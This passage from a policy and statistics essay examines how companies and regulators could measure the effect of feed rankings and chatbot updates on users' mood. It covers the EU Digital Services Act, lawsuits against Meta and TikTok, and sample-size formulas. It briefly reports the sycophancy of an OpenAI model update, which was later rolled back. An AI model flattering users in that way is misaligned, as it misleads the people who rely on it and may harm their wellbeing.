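A comparison group also removes much of the error caused by false positives. Suppose that 0.10% of people using the old model are in crisis, and 0.12% of people using the new one. A classifier that finds 80% of cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 0.180% of the first group and 0.196% of the second. Both figures are far too high, but the gap of 0.016 percentage points is close to the true gap of 0.020 because the false positives in the two groups nearly cancel out. This works only if the new model doesn't change how openly people write about their distress, so the company would also need surveys.

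Keeping some people on the old model for months would let researchers separate grief over losing it from the new model's lasting effects. Suppose, with invented figures, that a less flattering model lowers mood by 0.05 SD in the first week, because people miss the old one, but raises it by 0.02 SD after three months, because they see more of their friends. A company that tested the model for only two weeks would reject it. If the company moved everyone to the new model before the three months were up, it would have no comparison group for measuring the later benefit.

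The company must also choose at random which users keep the old model. When OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025, customers chose whether to go back to it, so those who did were probably more attached to it than those who stayed on GPT-5.

Randomly assigning users to the old or new model would still leave some problems. Users on the old model would read about the new one, and some might worry about losing theirs, as the Replika experiment suggests. Others would switch to a rival chatbot. The company would also need users' consent and a rule for stopping early if one group did clearly worse.

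OpenAI already has most of what it needs to measure how an update affects mood, since it runs A/B tests and released the April update over two days. It would have to release updates more slowly, keep a comparison group and ask users about their mood. After the rollback, it promised to test for sycophancy before each release and said it might add an "alpha" phase in which interested users try a model early. These volunteers could report problems that the ratings miss, but they wouldn't provide a comparison group.

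## What the EU and other regulators can require companies to measure

OpenAI could learn how an update affects its users' mood by releasing it in stages and asking people how they feel. It has little commercial reason to do this, but a law could require it. The EU has gone furthest with the Digital Services Act (DSA), formally *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). The Act requires the largest platforms to look for risks to their users' mental well-being, but not to measure how users feel.

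### A duty to look for risks

The strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these companies to assess the "systemic risks" that come from the design or use of their services. They must do this at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces the legal text, which lists "serious negative consequences to the person's physical and mental well-being" among the risks. Companies must consider how the design of their recommender systems influences each risk.

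It's unclear whether a small shift across a whole population would count as "serious". If a new ranking lowered everyone's affect by 0.06 SD, about 650,000 more people per 100 million users would fall below the "very low" line used earlier. A regulator could reasonably call that serious, but the company could answer that the Act refers to consequences for "the person", and that nobody's affect had fallen by more than 0.06 SD.

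The timing rule leaves another gap. Talaga and colleagues found that Facebook and Meta announced a policy change about every eight days between 2016 and 2025. Most changes like these would fall between two annual assessments, and the company is the first to judge which are critical.

Article 37 adds a yearly audit by an independent firm, at the company's expense. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A company that assessed the risk diligently could therefore pass even if its users became gloomier. Auditors also lack a standard measure of well-being to check the company's statements against. Knight Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) argues that consistent metrics would make risk assessments much stronger, and that platforms aren't well placed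 to develop comparable ones alone.

### One request for data

A researcher who suspects that a video platform's new ranking is lowering users' mood can apply under Article 40 for the platform's internal data as a "vetted researcher". The researcher must work for a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They must also explain why they need the data and agree to publish their results free of charge.

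The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, often Ireland, then sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and can do so only if it doesn't have the data or if releasing them would endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative.

| What she asks for | What the platform can supply |
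|---|---|
| Launch dates in each country | Exact dates |
| Who got the new ranking first, and whether chance decided | Full records, if it ran an A/B test |
| The videos that each version showed | Logs, for as long as it keeps them |
| Time spent, "not interested" taps, deleted accounts | Full records, but these are only indirect evidence of mood |
| How users felt before and after | Nothing, unless it asked them |

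The EU's detailed rules for data requests under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act mention A/B test results among the data that researchers can seek. A researcher might therefore obtain a randomised comparison, which outsiders have rarely had, and find that a new ranking led people to watch more sad videos. She still couldn't say whether it made them sadder unless the company had measured their mood, because Article 40 gives access to data that a company already holds and doesn't oblige it to collect more.

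A researcher could try to survey users herself. Suppose the platform has kept a random 1% of users on the old ranking. If she recruits 10,000 users through advertisements, only about 100 of them will be in that group, and to reach 5,000 she would need half a million volunteers. The platform could easily solve this by showing her questionnaire to users in the group, but Article 40 of the Digital Services Act doesn't require it to. If approval takes several months, the platform may also have moved everyone to the new ranking by then, leaving no comparison group.

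Article 38 of the DSA makes large platforms offer a version of the feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. A difference in mood between people who use this version and people who use the usual one may not be caused by the feed, because people choose whether to switch, and some may switch because the usual feed upsets them.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take visitors away from news sites. Vetted access suits that question better than one about mood because companies routinely record clicks. Researchers also have to know what to ask for. AlgorithmWatch complained in *Researching Systemic Risks under the DSA* (2024) that outsiders have much less information than others for deciding which risks to study. The researcher in Ghent, for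 example, may never hear that the ranking changed.

### What TikTok's risk assessments left out

Platforms published their first risk assessments and audits in late 2024. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group (2025) reviewed these reports and described them as part of a learning exercise in which each round should improve on the last.

TikTok's assessments have had the closest official scrutiny, because the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, compared them with the company's internal data. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists indicators of compulsive use that TikTok had disregarded, such as how much time minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it.

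Both indicators are sensible, and night-time use probably makes some teenagers lose sleep. But they measure behaviour, so TikTok could add both and still have no evidence of how its users feel.

EU officials also combine the platforms' findings in an annual report. In *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, Scott (2025) describes how the Commission and national regulators reviewed the assessments to identify the most prominent and recurrent risks. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the report for summarising what companies, campaigners and academics had already made public. The EU report did not judge whether any platform had complied, and it identified no good practices, although the DSA requires it to include them.

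### The case against TikTok's feed

By December 2026, the Commission had issued three preliminary findings against TikTok in one year. The first, in February, concerned addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called this finding "categorically false". The second, in July, concerned minors' accounts.

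The third is the closest any regulator has come to addressing mood. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, from 6 November, concerns "rabbit holes", in which the feed responds to a user's interest in sadness, isolation or body image by recommending more and more of the same. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials believe this is the first enforcement action anywhere against a major platform's engagement-based ranking.

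Investigators obtained TikTok's internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, because they wanted to study the effect of repetition. They also tested the company's remedies and found that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. One official said the team "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

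This was essentially an algorithm audit, so it is evidence about what TikTok showed people. The Commission relies on its experts and existing research for the claim that such sequences harm mental health. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) describes similar work by Amnesty International, which found that the feed could draw children who engaged with videos about mental health towards depressive and suicidal content. Amnesty also interviewed young people and bereaved parents. Neither investigation estimated how much the feed changes the average user's mood.

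The Commission doesn't legally need to estimate TikTok's effect on mood. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the case rests on TikTok's failure to assess the risk adequately (Article 34) and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against it (Article 35). This makes sense because a regulator that had to prove a drop in mood first would depend on experiments that only TikTok can run. It also means that the Commission could win without anyone learning how large the effect is.

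TikTok can still challenge the evidence. Outsiders will find that evidence hard to judge because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker cites a report that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, hoped for up to $186 billion in revenue in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion.

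The Commission wants TikTok to recommend videos according to what users explicitly say they want, and less according to how long they watch. The study by Milli and colleagues offers some support for this change. Its participants felt better after reading the tweets they had asked for, though the method partly guaranteed that result. Companies can settle a DSA case by offering binding commitments. If TikTok offered to introduce the new ranking to randomly chosen users first and to survey both groups, the surveys could provide the missing measurement.

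### ChatGPT, but mainly as a search engine

The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* (31 August 2026) classes ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which puts it under the strictest tier of the DSA. From January 2027, OpenAI must meet extra duties, which include assessing risks to well-being.

The classification matters because people who confide in ChatGPT are mostly not searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine cite 159.1 million EU users for the search function, which is only part of ChatGPT's audience. They think the chat function may count as a "related system" that OpenAI also has to assess, but the Commission hasn't settled this. When the Commission designated Snapchat, it included the social network but left out private messaging.

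If the rules cover ChatGPT's chat function, vetted researchers could ask OpenAI for the results of its A/B tests, including any survey of users' feelings. Otherwise, OpenAI might assess how ChatGPT chooses and cites health websites but report little about people who talk to it every night.

### Why manipulation is a different question

The EU's AI Act, a separate law from 2024, seems a better fit for chatbots, but its ban on manipulation is limited. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

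A change in mood is neither necessary nor sufficient for illegal manipulation. If a chatbot uses false warnings to talk a man into handing over his savings, that could well be illegal manipulation, even if he feels wonderful about it for months. If an update makes a chatbot's replies slightly bleaker and lowers a million users' mood by 0.05 SD, the ban on manipulation probably doesn't apply, because the update hasn't necessarily changed anyone's decisions.

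A randomised experiment can show that a system lowers average affect without explaining how, but to prove manipulation, a regulator would have to identify the technique and show that it bypassed people's judgement. An experiment showing that users of one version made different choices would not be enough, because honest advice also changes people's choices.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) uses a similar idea. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess four specified risks from their most powerful models, including harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale or among important decision-makers. They also agree to report serious incidents, including serious harm to a person's mental health. These reports may reveal acute cases, but like OpenAI's counts of distressed users, they lack a comparison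 with similar people who don't use the model.

### Chatbot reports in California and Virginia's warning

American states have focused on acute harm. California's law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. From July 2027, the reports must include how many times a chatbot referred users to crisis services. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, notes that New York's similar law does not require such reports. Washington and Oregon require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and have tighter rules for users who may be minors.

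A count of referrals is hard to interpret because it depends on how often the chatbot refers distressed users as well as on how many there are. If 10,000 users a year mention suicidal thoughts and a chatbot refers half of them, the company reports 5,000 referrals. If the company improves the chatbot so that it refers 80%, it reports 8,000, even though users' distress hasn't changed.

In August 2026 JCOTS, a commission that advises Virginia's legislature on technology, reviewed the evidence in *AI Chatbots*. The report counts almost 100 chatbot bills introduced in US states during the year, with 16 states passing laws by the end of July. It finds little evidence for "generalizable, population-level, causal connections" between chatbot design and emotional harm. That is a fair description of the evidence. The British experiment by Kirk and colleagues randomised one design feature, friendliness,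 but found no average effect on emotional health after a month.

JCOTS still recommends legislation. It argues that the extreme harms to some users are serious enough to act on now, and that a lack of public data delayed intervention in social media. One of its proposals would make companies disclose more so that independent researchers can build up the evidence. Disclosure would help, but causal evidence would also require companies to keep comparison groups and ask people how they feel.

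### What lawsuits have revealed

Lawsuits have revealed some of the research that companies did carry out. *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), a November Reuters story carried by Insurance Journal, covers filings by US school districts that are suing Meta and other platforms. It describes a 2020 project called Mercury, in which Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen to test the effects of leaving Facebook. According to internal documents, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

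The filing alleges that Meta then ended the project and declared the findings tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. One Meta researcher insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another compared keeping quiet about the findings to how tobacco companies had behaved. According to the filing, Meta also told Congress that it couldn't quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

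Meta's spokesman Andy Stone replied that the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. In posts quoted by LegalReader, Stone called the study a pilot and said it had only shown that people who already thought Facebook was bad for them felt better without it. According to Fast Company, Stone suggested that Meta was disappointed by the study's failure to overcome such "expectation effects", not by its results.

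Stone's objection is a good one, but it is a reason to run a better study, and Meta took part in one the same year. That experiment, by Allcott and colleagues, gave its comparison group a week off partly to deal with the problem Stone raised, and it also found that people felt slightly better without Facebook. So the company didn't suppress all such research, though the results on mood came out only in 2025. Reuters' account gives neither the size of Mercury's effects nor the number of participants, so it is hard to say how much the study adds. Mercury was also about Facebook, not Instagram, and a corrected version of the story by Horwitz (2025), *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*, removed Instagram from the opening paragraphs.

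In August 2026, US states accused Meta at trial of hiding research on teenagers, according to The Irish Times' *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction* (2026). Meta settled within days. The initial terms covered 47 states and ended the trial, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), so the court never ruled on what the research showed.

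Documents show that TikTok had kept the kind of comparison group a study of mood would need. When it changed its algorithm to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, it withheld the change from about 10% of users. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the group consisted of about 15 million Americans and that TikTok kept it to measure engagement. The group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) quotes an internal review, which found that 73% of the videos he viewed in his last two weeks had themes of sadness or personal struggles. TikTok told Bloomberg, which first reported the review, that it continues to invest significantly in safety.

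A New York lawsuit alleges that TikTok gave some minors safety features that did nothing, to see how this affected engagement and advertising revenue, according to Tech Times UK's *TikTok Gave Kids Fake 'Placebo' Safety Buttons in Twisted Tests* (2026). TikTok disputes the allegations. Placebos are also the standard way to control for Stone's expectation effects, since people who press a dummy button expect as much as those who press a real one. The same design could have been a very good study if it had used informed adults and asked about mood.

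### Should measurement be compulsory?

Supporters of compulsory measurement point out that only the company can run randomized experiments with its ranking or chatbot across all its users. Outsiders can use browser extensions to change only a few thousand feeds, mostly on desktop computers. Eric Lin, a Stanford psychiatrist who testified for Washington's chatbot law, told Mills Rodrigo that more data from the big AI companies would allow better-informed decisions.

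In the lawsuits, Meta's internal research became evidence against it. A company that had never asked its users how they felt would have had no such research to hand over, so a cautious lawyer may advise against measurement as long as it is voluntary. Requiring every large platform to measure users' moods would remove the legal advantage of not doing so.

The most obvious objection to mandatory measurement is privacy. To detect distress in chatbot conversations, software has to scan messages that people may not have shown to anyone else. Records of who seemed depressed would be valuable to advertisers, insurers and blackmailers, and a legal duty to measure could give companies a reason to keep them.

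Ifländer and colleagues warn that detecting people's emotions can violate their privacy and lead them to censor themselves, and that such systems misread some demographic groups more than others. A company that builds a classifier to report users' sadness to regulators could also use it in its ranking algorithm, perhaps to find when someone is most likely to keep scrolling. EU law offers limited protection. The AI Act bans most systems that infer emotions at work or in school, but the Commission interprets the ban as covering only systems that use biometric data such as faces and voices, not those that analyze typed messages.

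These objections are much stronger against inferring emotions than against asking about them. A law could require a platform to invite random samples of users on the old and new rankings to answer a short questionnaire and publish only the averages for each group. Nobody would need to read private messages or build a classifier. People who didn't want to answer could scroll past, though this would make the sample less representative.

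Consent to the ranking itself is a harder problem. Facebook's 2012 experiment caused outrage because users didn't know about it, and the teenager in TikTok's comparison group can't have known that the company was withholding a safety measure from him. A law that required comparison groups would have to exclude children from some tests, forbid companies to withhold protections they already believe to work, and set rules for stopping tests early. Testing an ordinary ranking change is less objectionable when nobody knows which version is better. Companies already run such tests without asking users, and they would at least learn from a survey whether they were making people unhappy.

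If regulators judged chatbots by how users felt straight after a conversation, companies would have a reason to make the chatbots friendlier, even if the benefit didn't last. The law would also have to specify the smallest change in mood that a test must be able to detect. Otherwise a company could survey 200 people with its new ranking and 200 with the old one, find no significant difference and declare the new ranking harmless.

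## How small a shift each method could detect

A company that surveyed 200 users with its new ranking and 200 with the old one would probably miss any difference in mood smaller than about 0.2 SD. That is more than three times the improvement that Allcott and colleagues found when people left Facebook for five extra weeks. Readers can therefore learn little about a ranking from a result of "no significant difference" unless the company also reports how small a difference its survey could have detected.

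### How many people a study needs

A study's power is its chance of detecting a real effect, and statisticians usually aim for 80%. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest real effect the study would detect with that probability.

Suppose a study has *n* people in each of two groups and measures mood in standard deviations. Even if the ranking has no effect, the two averages will differ a little by chance. The typical size of that difference is the standard error:

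*standard error = √(2 ÷ n)*

Under the usual 5% rule, a difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, about half of all studies would land below the threshold and miss it. For 80% of studies to land above it, the true effect *d* must be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

*d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 ÷ n)*

Solving for *n* gives a simple rule:

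*people per group ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²*

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people:

| True effect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.125 SD | 1,000 |
| 0.06 SD | 4,400 |
| 0.02 SD | 39,000 |
| 0.001 SD | 15.7 million |

The numbers in the table count people who answer the survey, not everyone who receives it. Even if all of the about 15 million Americans in TikTok's comparison group had answered, the group would have been slightly too small to detect the shift in the last row.

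The first row also applies to a regulator that surveys 1,000 people one week and another 1,000 the next. These surveys would reliably detect only changes of about 0.125 SD or more, and would detect a drop of 0.06 SD about one time in four. Even larger surveys wouldn't show what caused the drop.

Surveying the same people before and after a change reduces the sample needed. If the two answers have a correlation of *r*, adjusting for the first multiplies the required sample by 1 − *r*², so a correlation of 0.7 roughly halves it. The six-month feed experiment by Stray and colleagues could have detected effects of about 0.10 SD using only the 3,739 answers to its final survey. By also using two earlier surveys, it found a significant change of 0.027 SD in political hostility. Repeated surveys would probably help less with measuring mood, because mood varies more from month to month than dislike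 of a party does.

### The cases side by side

The rule also works in reverse. A study's minimum detectable effect is 2.8 times its standard error, or about 0.7 times the width of its 95% interval. The fifth column of the table uses this calculation where the published figures allow it.

| Study | What changed, and for how long | Whose affect, and how measured | Effect | Detectable effect | Spillovers included? |
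|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kramer and colleagues | Fewer emotional posts in the feed, 1 week | About 155,000 Facebook users per group; words in their posts | 0.02 SD at most | 0.01 SD | No |
| Coviello and colleagues | Rain on friends in other cities, same day | Facebook users in 100 US cities; words in their posts | 1 to 2 extra posts among friends for each post | – | Only those between cities |
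| Braghieri and colleagues | Facebook's arrival, up to two semesters earlier than elsewhere | US students; index of poor mental health | 0.085 SD worse | 0.09 SD | Within a college |
| eSafety | Age limit for accounts, first 3 months | 803 Australian children; wellbeing and distress | No reported change | About 0.1 SD | Yes, but no comparison group |
| Allcott and colleagues | 5 extra weeks off Facebook | US adults; mood over four weeks | 0.060 SD better | 0.04 SD | No |
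| Milli and colleagues | Ranked instead of newest tweets, one sitting | 806 US Twitter users; reaction to each tweet | Anger up 0.27 SD | – | No |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts, 7 days | 1,256 US users of X; in-feed survey | Anger changed by 5 points in 100 | 4 points | No |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked feed switched off, 7 weeks | US users of X; satisfaction with life | No significant effect | 0.06 SD | No |
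| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings, up to 6 months | US users of three platforms; wellbeing | No significant effect | 0.10 SD or less | No |
| Fang and colleagues | Voice or text in ChatGPT, 4 weeks | 981 adults; loneliness and three other outcomes | No significant effect | 0.22 SD | No |
| Kirk and colleagues | Friendlier or colder chatbot, 4 weeks | 2,028 British adults; emotional health | 0.00 SD | 0.07 SD | No |
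| De Freitas and colleagues | Replika update, first weeks | 3,784 Reddit users; negative posts | Share up from 25% to 38% | – | Yes, but no comparison group |

The effects in this table can't be ranked by size because each standard deviation measures the spread of something different. The 0.02 SD in Facebook's 2012 experiment is in standard deviations of emotional word use, the 0.27 SD on Twitter is in those of reactions to single tweets, and the 0.06 SD from leaving Facebook is in those of mood over a month.

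The smallest effect the college study could reliably detect was slightly larger than the one it reported. When a study has limited power, only its larger estimates reach statistical significance, so its significant estimates tend to be too high. This is another reason to treat 0.085 SD as a rough figure. The ChatGPT experiment was so imprecise that it provides almost no evidence about effects the size of Facebook's.

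The studies in the table that can detect the smallest effects assigned individual users at random, so they leave out most spillovers. Those that include spillovers are less precise or have no comparison group.

### When a few people are badly affected

If a chatbot update lowers mood by one standard deviation (SD) in 1% of users and doesn't change anyone else's, the average falls by 0.01 SD. A study would need about 157,000 people per group to detect that drop. If researchers knew which 1% to survey, 16 people per group would be enough.

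Researchers can't know which users are affected, but they can narrow the search. Suppose all the affected users are among the tenth who used the chatbot most before the update. Average mood in that tenth would then fall by 0.1 SD, which a study could detect with about 1,600 of these heavy users per group. Researchers have to define heavy users by their use before the update, because the update may change how much people talk to the chatbot.

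Counting people with "very low" affect helps mainly when the harm falls on people who were already unhappy. If the 1% who are harmed are a cross-section of users, the share with very low affect rises from 5% to about 5.2%, and detecting that rise takes about 170,000 people per group. If they all come from the unhappiest fifth, the share rises to 5.75%, and 14,000 people per group are enough.

For a rare outcome such as suicidal planning, researchers can compare the two rates, *p₁* and *p₂*, directly:

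*people per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

Detecting a rise from 0.10% to 0.15% requires about 78,000 people per group. That is about half the 157,000 in the first example, even though the rise affects one user in 2,000 rather than one in 100. Detecting the same harm through average mood would take about 63 million people per group, even if each affected person's mood fell by a full standard deviation.

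The figure of 78,000 applies only if researchers can identify every case correctly. With a classifier that finds 80% of cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of other users, they would need about 196,000 people per group. A company could easily reach that number by analysing conversations, but it would be hard to survey that many people.

### The price of including spillovers

Spillovers can be larger than the direct effect. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Facebook showed users which of their friends had voted. The message produced about 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw it and another 280,000 through their friends. Comparing individual users would have detected less than a fifth of the total.

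Researchers can include more of these effects by assigning whole groups of connected people to the same condition. *Graph Cluster Randomization* (2013) proposed finding such groups in the network of users' connections. *Network experimentation at scale* (Karrer, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes the system Facebook later built to run such experiments, with groups based on social ties or geography.

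The cost is precision. People in the same town share weather, employers and local news, so the thousandth answer from a town adds less information than the first. The number of independent people that a sample is worth is:

*effective sample = people ÷ [1 + (people per area − 1) × within-area correlation]*

Suppose a trial covers 100 areas with 1,000 respondents each, and the within-area correlation is 0.01, meaning 1% of the variation in mood is between areas. The 100,000 respondents then give as much precision as 100,000 ÷ 10.99, or about 9,100, independent people. If half of the areas get the new ranking, the smallest detectable shift is about 0.06 SD. Assigning the same 100,000 people individually would lower it to 0.018 SD.

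Surveying more people in each area hardly helps. Doubling the respondents to 2,000 per area lowers the detectable shift only from 0.059 to 0.057 SD. Spreading the original 100,000 respondents over 1,000 smaller areas lowers it to 0.025 SD, but with smaller areas, more friends live in different areas, so the comparison misses more of the spillover between them.

Facebook tested a new way of replying to friends' stories, which are short-lived posts. The emoji replies that people received fell by 6.4% when Facebook assigned the new design to connected groups of users, but it found no significant change when it assigned the design to individuals, because people with the new design still received replies from friends with the old one. The true drop was probably larger than 6.4%, since only about 40% of users' connections were inside their own group.

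Another experiment promoted job adverts that had few applicants. Applications to jobs with no previous applicants rose by an estimated 71.8% (±5.1 points) when the promotion was assigned to individual users, and by 49.7% (±17.8 points) when it was assigned to whole commuting areas. The first estimate was too high because users who saw the promoted adverts applied before the comparison group, whose later applications no longer counted as first applications.

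Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect experiments on individuals to understate social media's effects in most cases. The jobs experiment shows that such experiments can also overstate effects, and the same could happen with mood. If a new ranking gives some users more replies by diverting them from other users, those who gain replies may feel better while the population's average mood stays the same.

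The better design depends on the size of the spillover. Suppose a ranking lowers a person's mood by 0.02 SD directly, and by 0.05 SD in total once everyone's friends have it too, roughly the ratio that the rainfall study suggests. An experiment that assigns 100,000 people individually would detect an effect nearly nine times in ten, but would estimate it at about 0.02 SD. The experiment with 100 areas would detect an effect only about two times in three, but its estimates would average 0.05 SD if all friendships were within areas. Facebook's system runs both kinds side by side by default, and the difference between their results measures the spillover.

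Better methods can recover some of the lost precision. Karrer and colleagues report that adjusting for earlier data cut standard errors by over 30% in experiments on commuting areas. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) reports that a revised way of forming groups at LinkedIn increased the sample size fivefold. Five times as many independent groups would cut the minimum detectable effect by more than half.

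### A lasting comparison group

A company could monitor a feed or chatbot year after year by combining methods from several studies in the table, though no single study's method would be enough. The most important part would be a holdout, a random 1% or so of users who stay on the old system for at least a year.

A holdout can detect the combined effect of many changes that each have a small effect. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms and four universities, reports that large platforms run 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. Suppose a company launches 100 changes, each of which lowers mood by 0.001 SD. Testing one change would require 15.7 million people per group. If the effects add up to 0.1 SD, comparing users who have all 100 changes with a holdout group that has none would require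 fewer than 1,600 people per group.

Twitter had such a group. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) reports that the company kept a random 1% of users on the chronological feed when it introduced its ranked feed in 2016. By 2020 this group included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, and Twitter compared it with a sample of ranked-feed users four times as large. The paper measured which politicians and news sources the ranking favoured, not users' mood. If 5% of each group had answered a question about mood, Twitter could have detected a shift of about 0.01 SD. The chronological group had also never had the ranked feed, so the comparison avoids the problem that people who leave a feed may keep habits they learned from it.

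Holdouts for single changes are rare, partly because of their cost. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) reports that WeChat Search ran only two long experiments on single changes during the period the paper covers. Netflix periodically keeps a small share of members on an older recommender to measure long-term progress, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026).

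Most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less. The workshop's participants thought that effects rarely change direction after that, except when the experiment changes content quality. Facebook once turned off some of its quality measures for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. The largest effects came from turning off the measures against clickbait and pages that exist mainly to show adverts. The participants were discussing engagement and revenue, and effects on mood may be no more stable.

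Only the company can run a holdout, though a law could require one. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* proposes continuous holdouts of 12 months or more, with published results and an independent audit. A holdout would still miss much of the spillover, because its members read posts by people who have the new system. It also can't show which of 100 changes caused the harm. Twitter kept changing its ranking during its experiment, partly because it used the comparison to improve the ranking.

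### Regional releases, surveys and a plan

Releasing larger changes to regions in a random order would capture spillovers within each region. The company would control the releases, and a regulator could draw the order. This method would miss influence between friends in different regions. With only 100 regions, it would also miss most shifts below 0.06 SD. Once every region has the change, slower effects can be measured only with the holdout.

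The company could measure mood by asking a short question in the feed or chatbot at random times. This would miss people who have quit, and feelings that develop after users close the app. If the company recorded who was in which group, an independent survey firm could phone random samples of both groups, including people who have quit. Fewer people would probably answer, though.

Outside researchers could run the surveys but would struggle to recruit enough people for an experiment. When Stray's team advertised its browser extension, each installation cost $50 to $90, so the team switched to market research firms (*Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update*). Only about 22% of the people who installed the extension answered the final survey. At those rates, getting 39,000 people in each of two groups to answer it would take about 360,000 installations and cost $18 million to $32 million.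 *How the DSA can enable a public science* (2025) argues that EU rules should let approved researchers run controlled experiments on the platforms themselves, with consent and oversight, which would avoid most of this cost.

The design would also need a separate analysis of the users most likely to suffer. The company can use its usage records to find people who use a chatbot for hours or scroll at night, and clinicians could help choose the groups. *Better Feeds* would require platforms to measure harm to at-risk groups and publish the totals. Such an analysis would still miss people whose usage looks normal and those too unwell to answer a survey. Linking the results to health records, with consent, would find some of them.

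Before each test, the company should register its questions, groups and analysis date with the regulator. Otherwise, it could check its holdout every week and report whichever result it liked. Even if nothing had changed, 52 independent weekly tests at the 5% level would produce two or three false alarms a year on average.

An auditor could check the results against the plan and ask about any departures from it. Stray and colleagues published their departures, including an engagement measure they had to replace after a software fault spoiled the data. A plan can also set the smallest shift that a test must be able to detect. If the regulator sets this at 0.02 SD, the company needs about 39,000 answers per group, or fewer if it can adjust for earlier answers. A plan can't reveal a harm that nobody thought to measure or correct a badly worded question.
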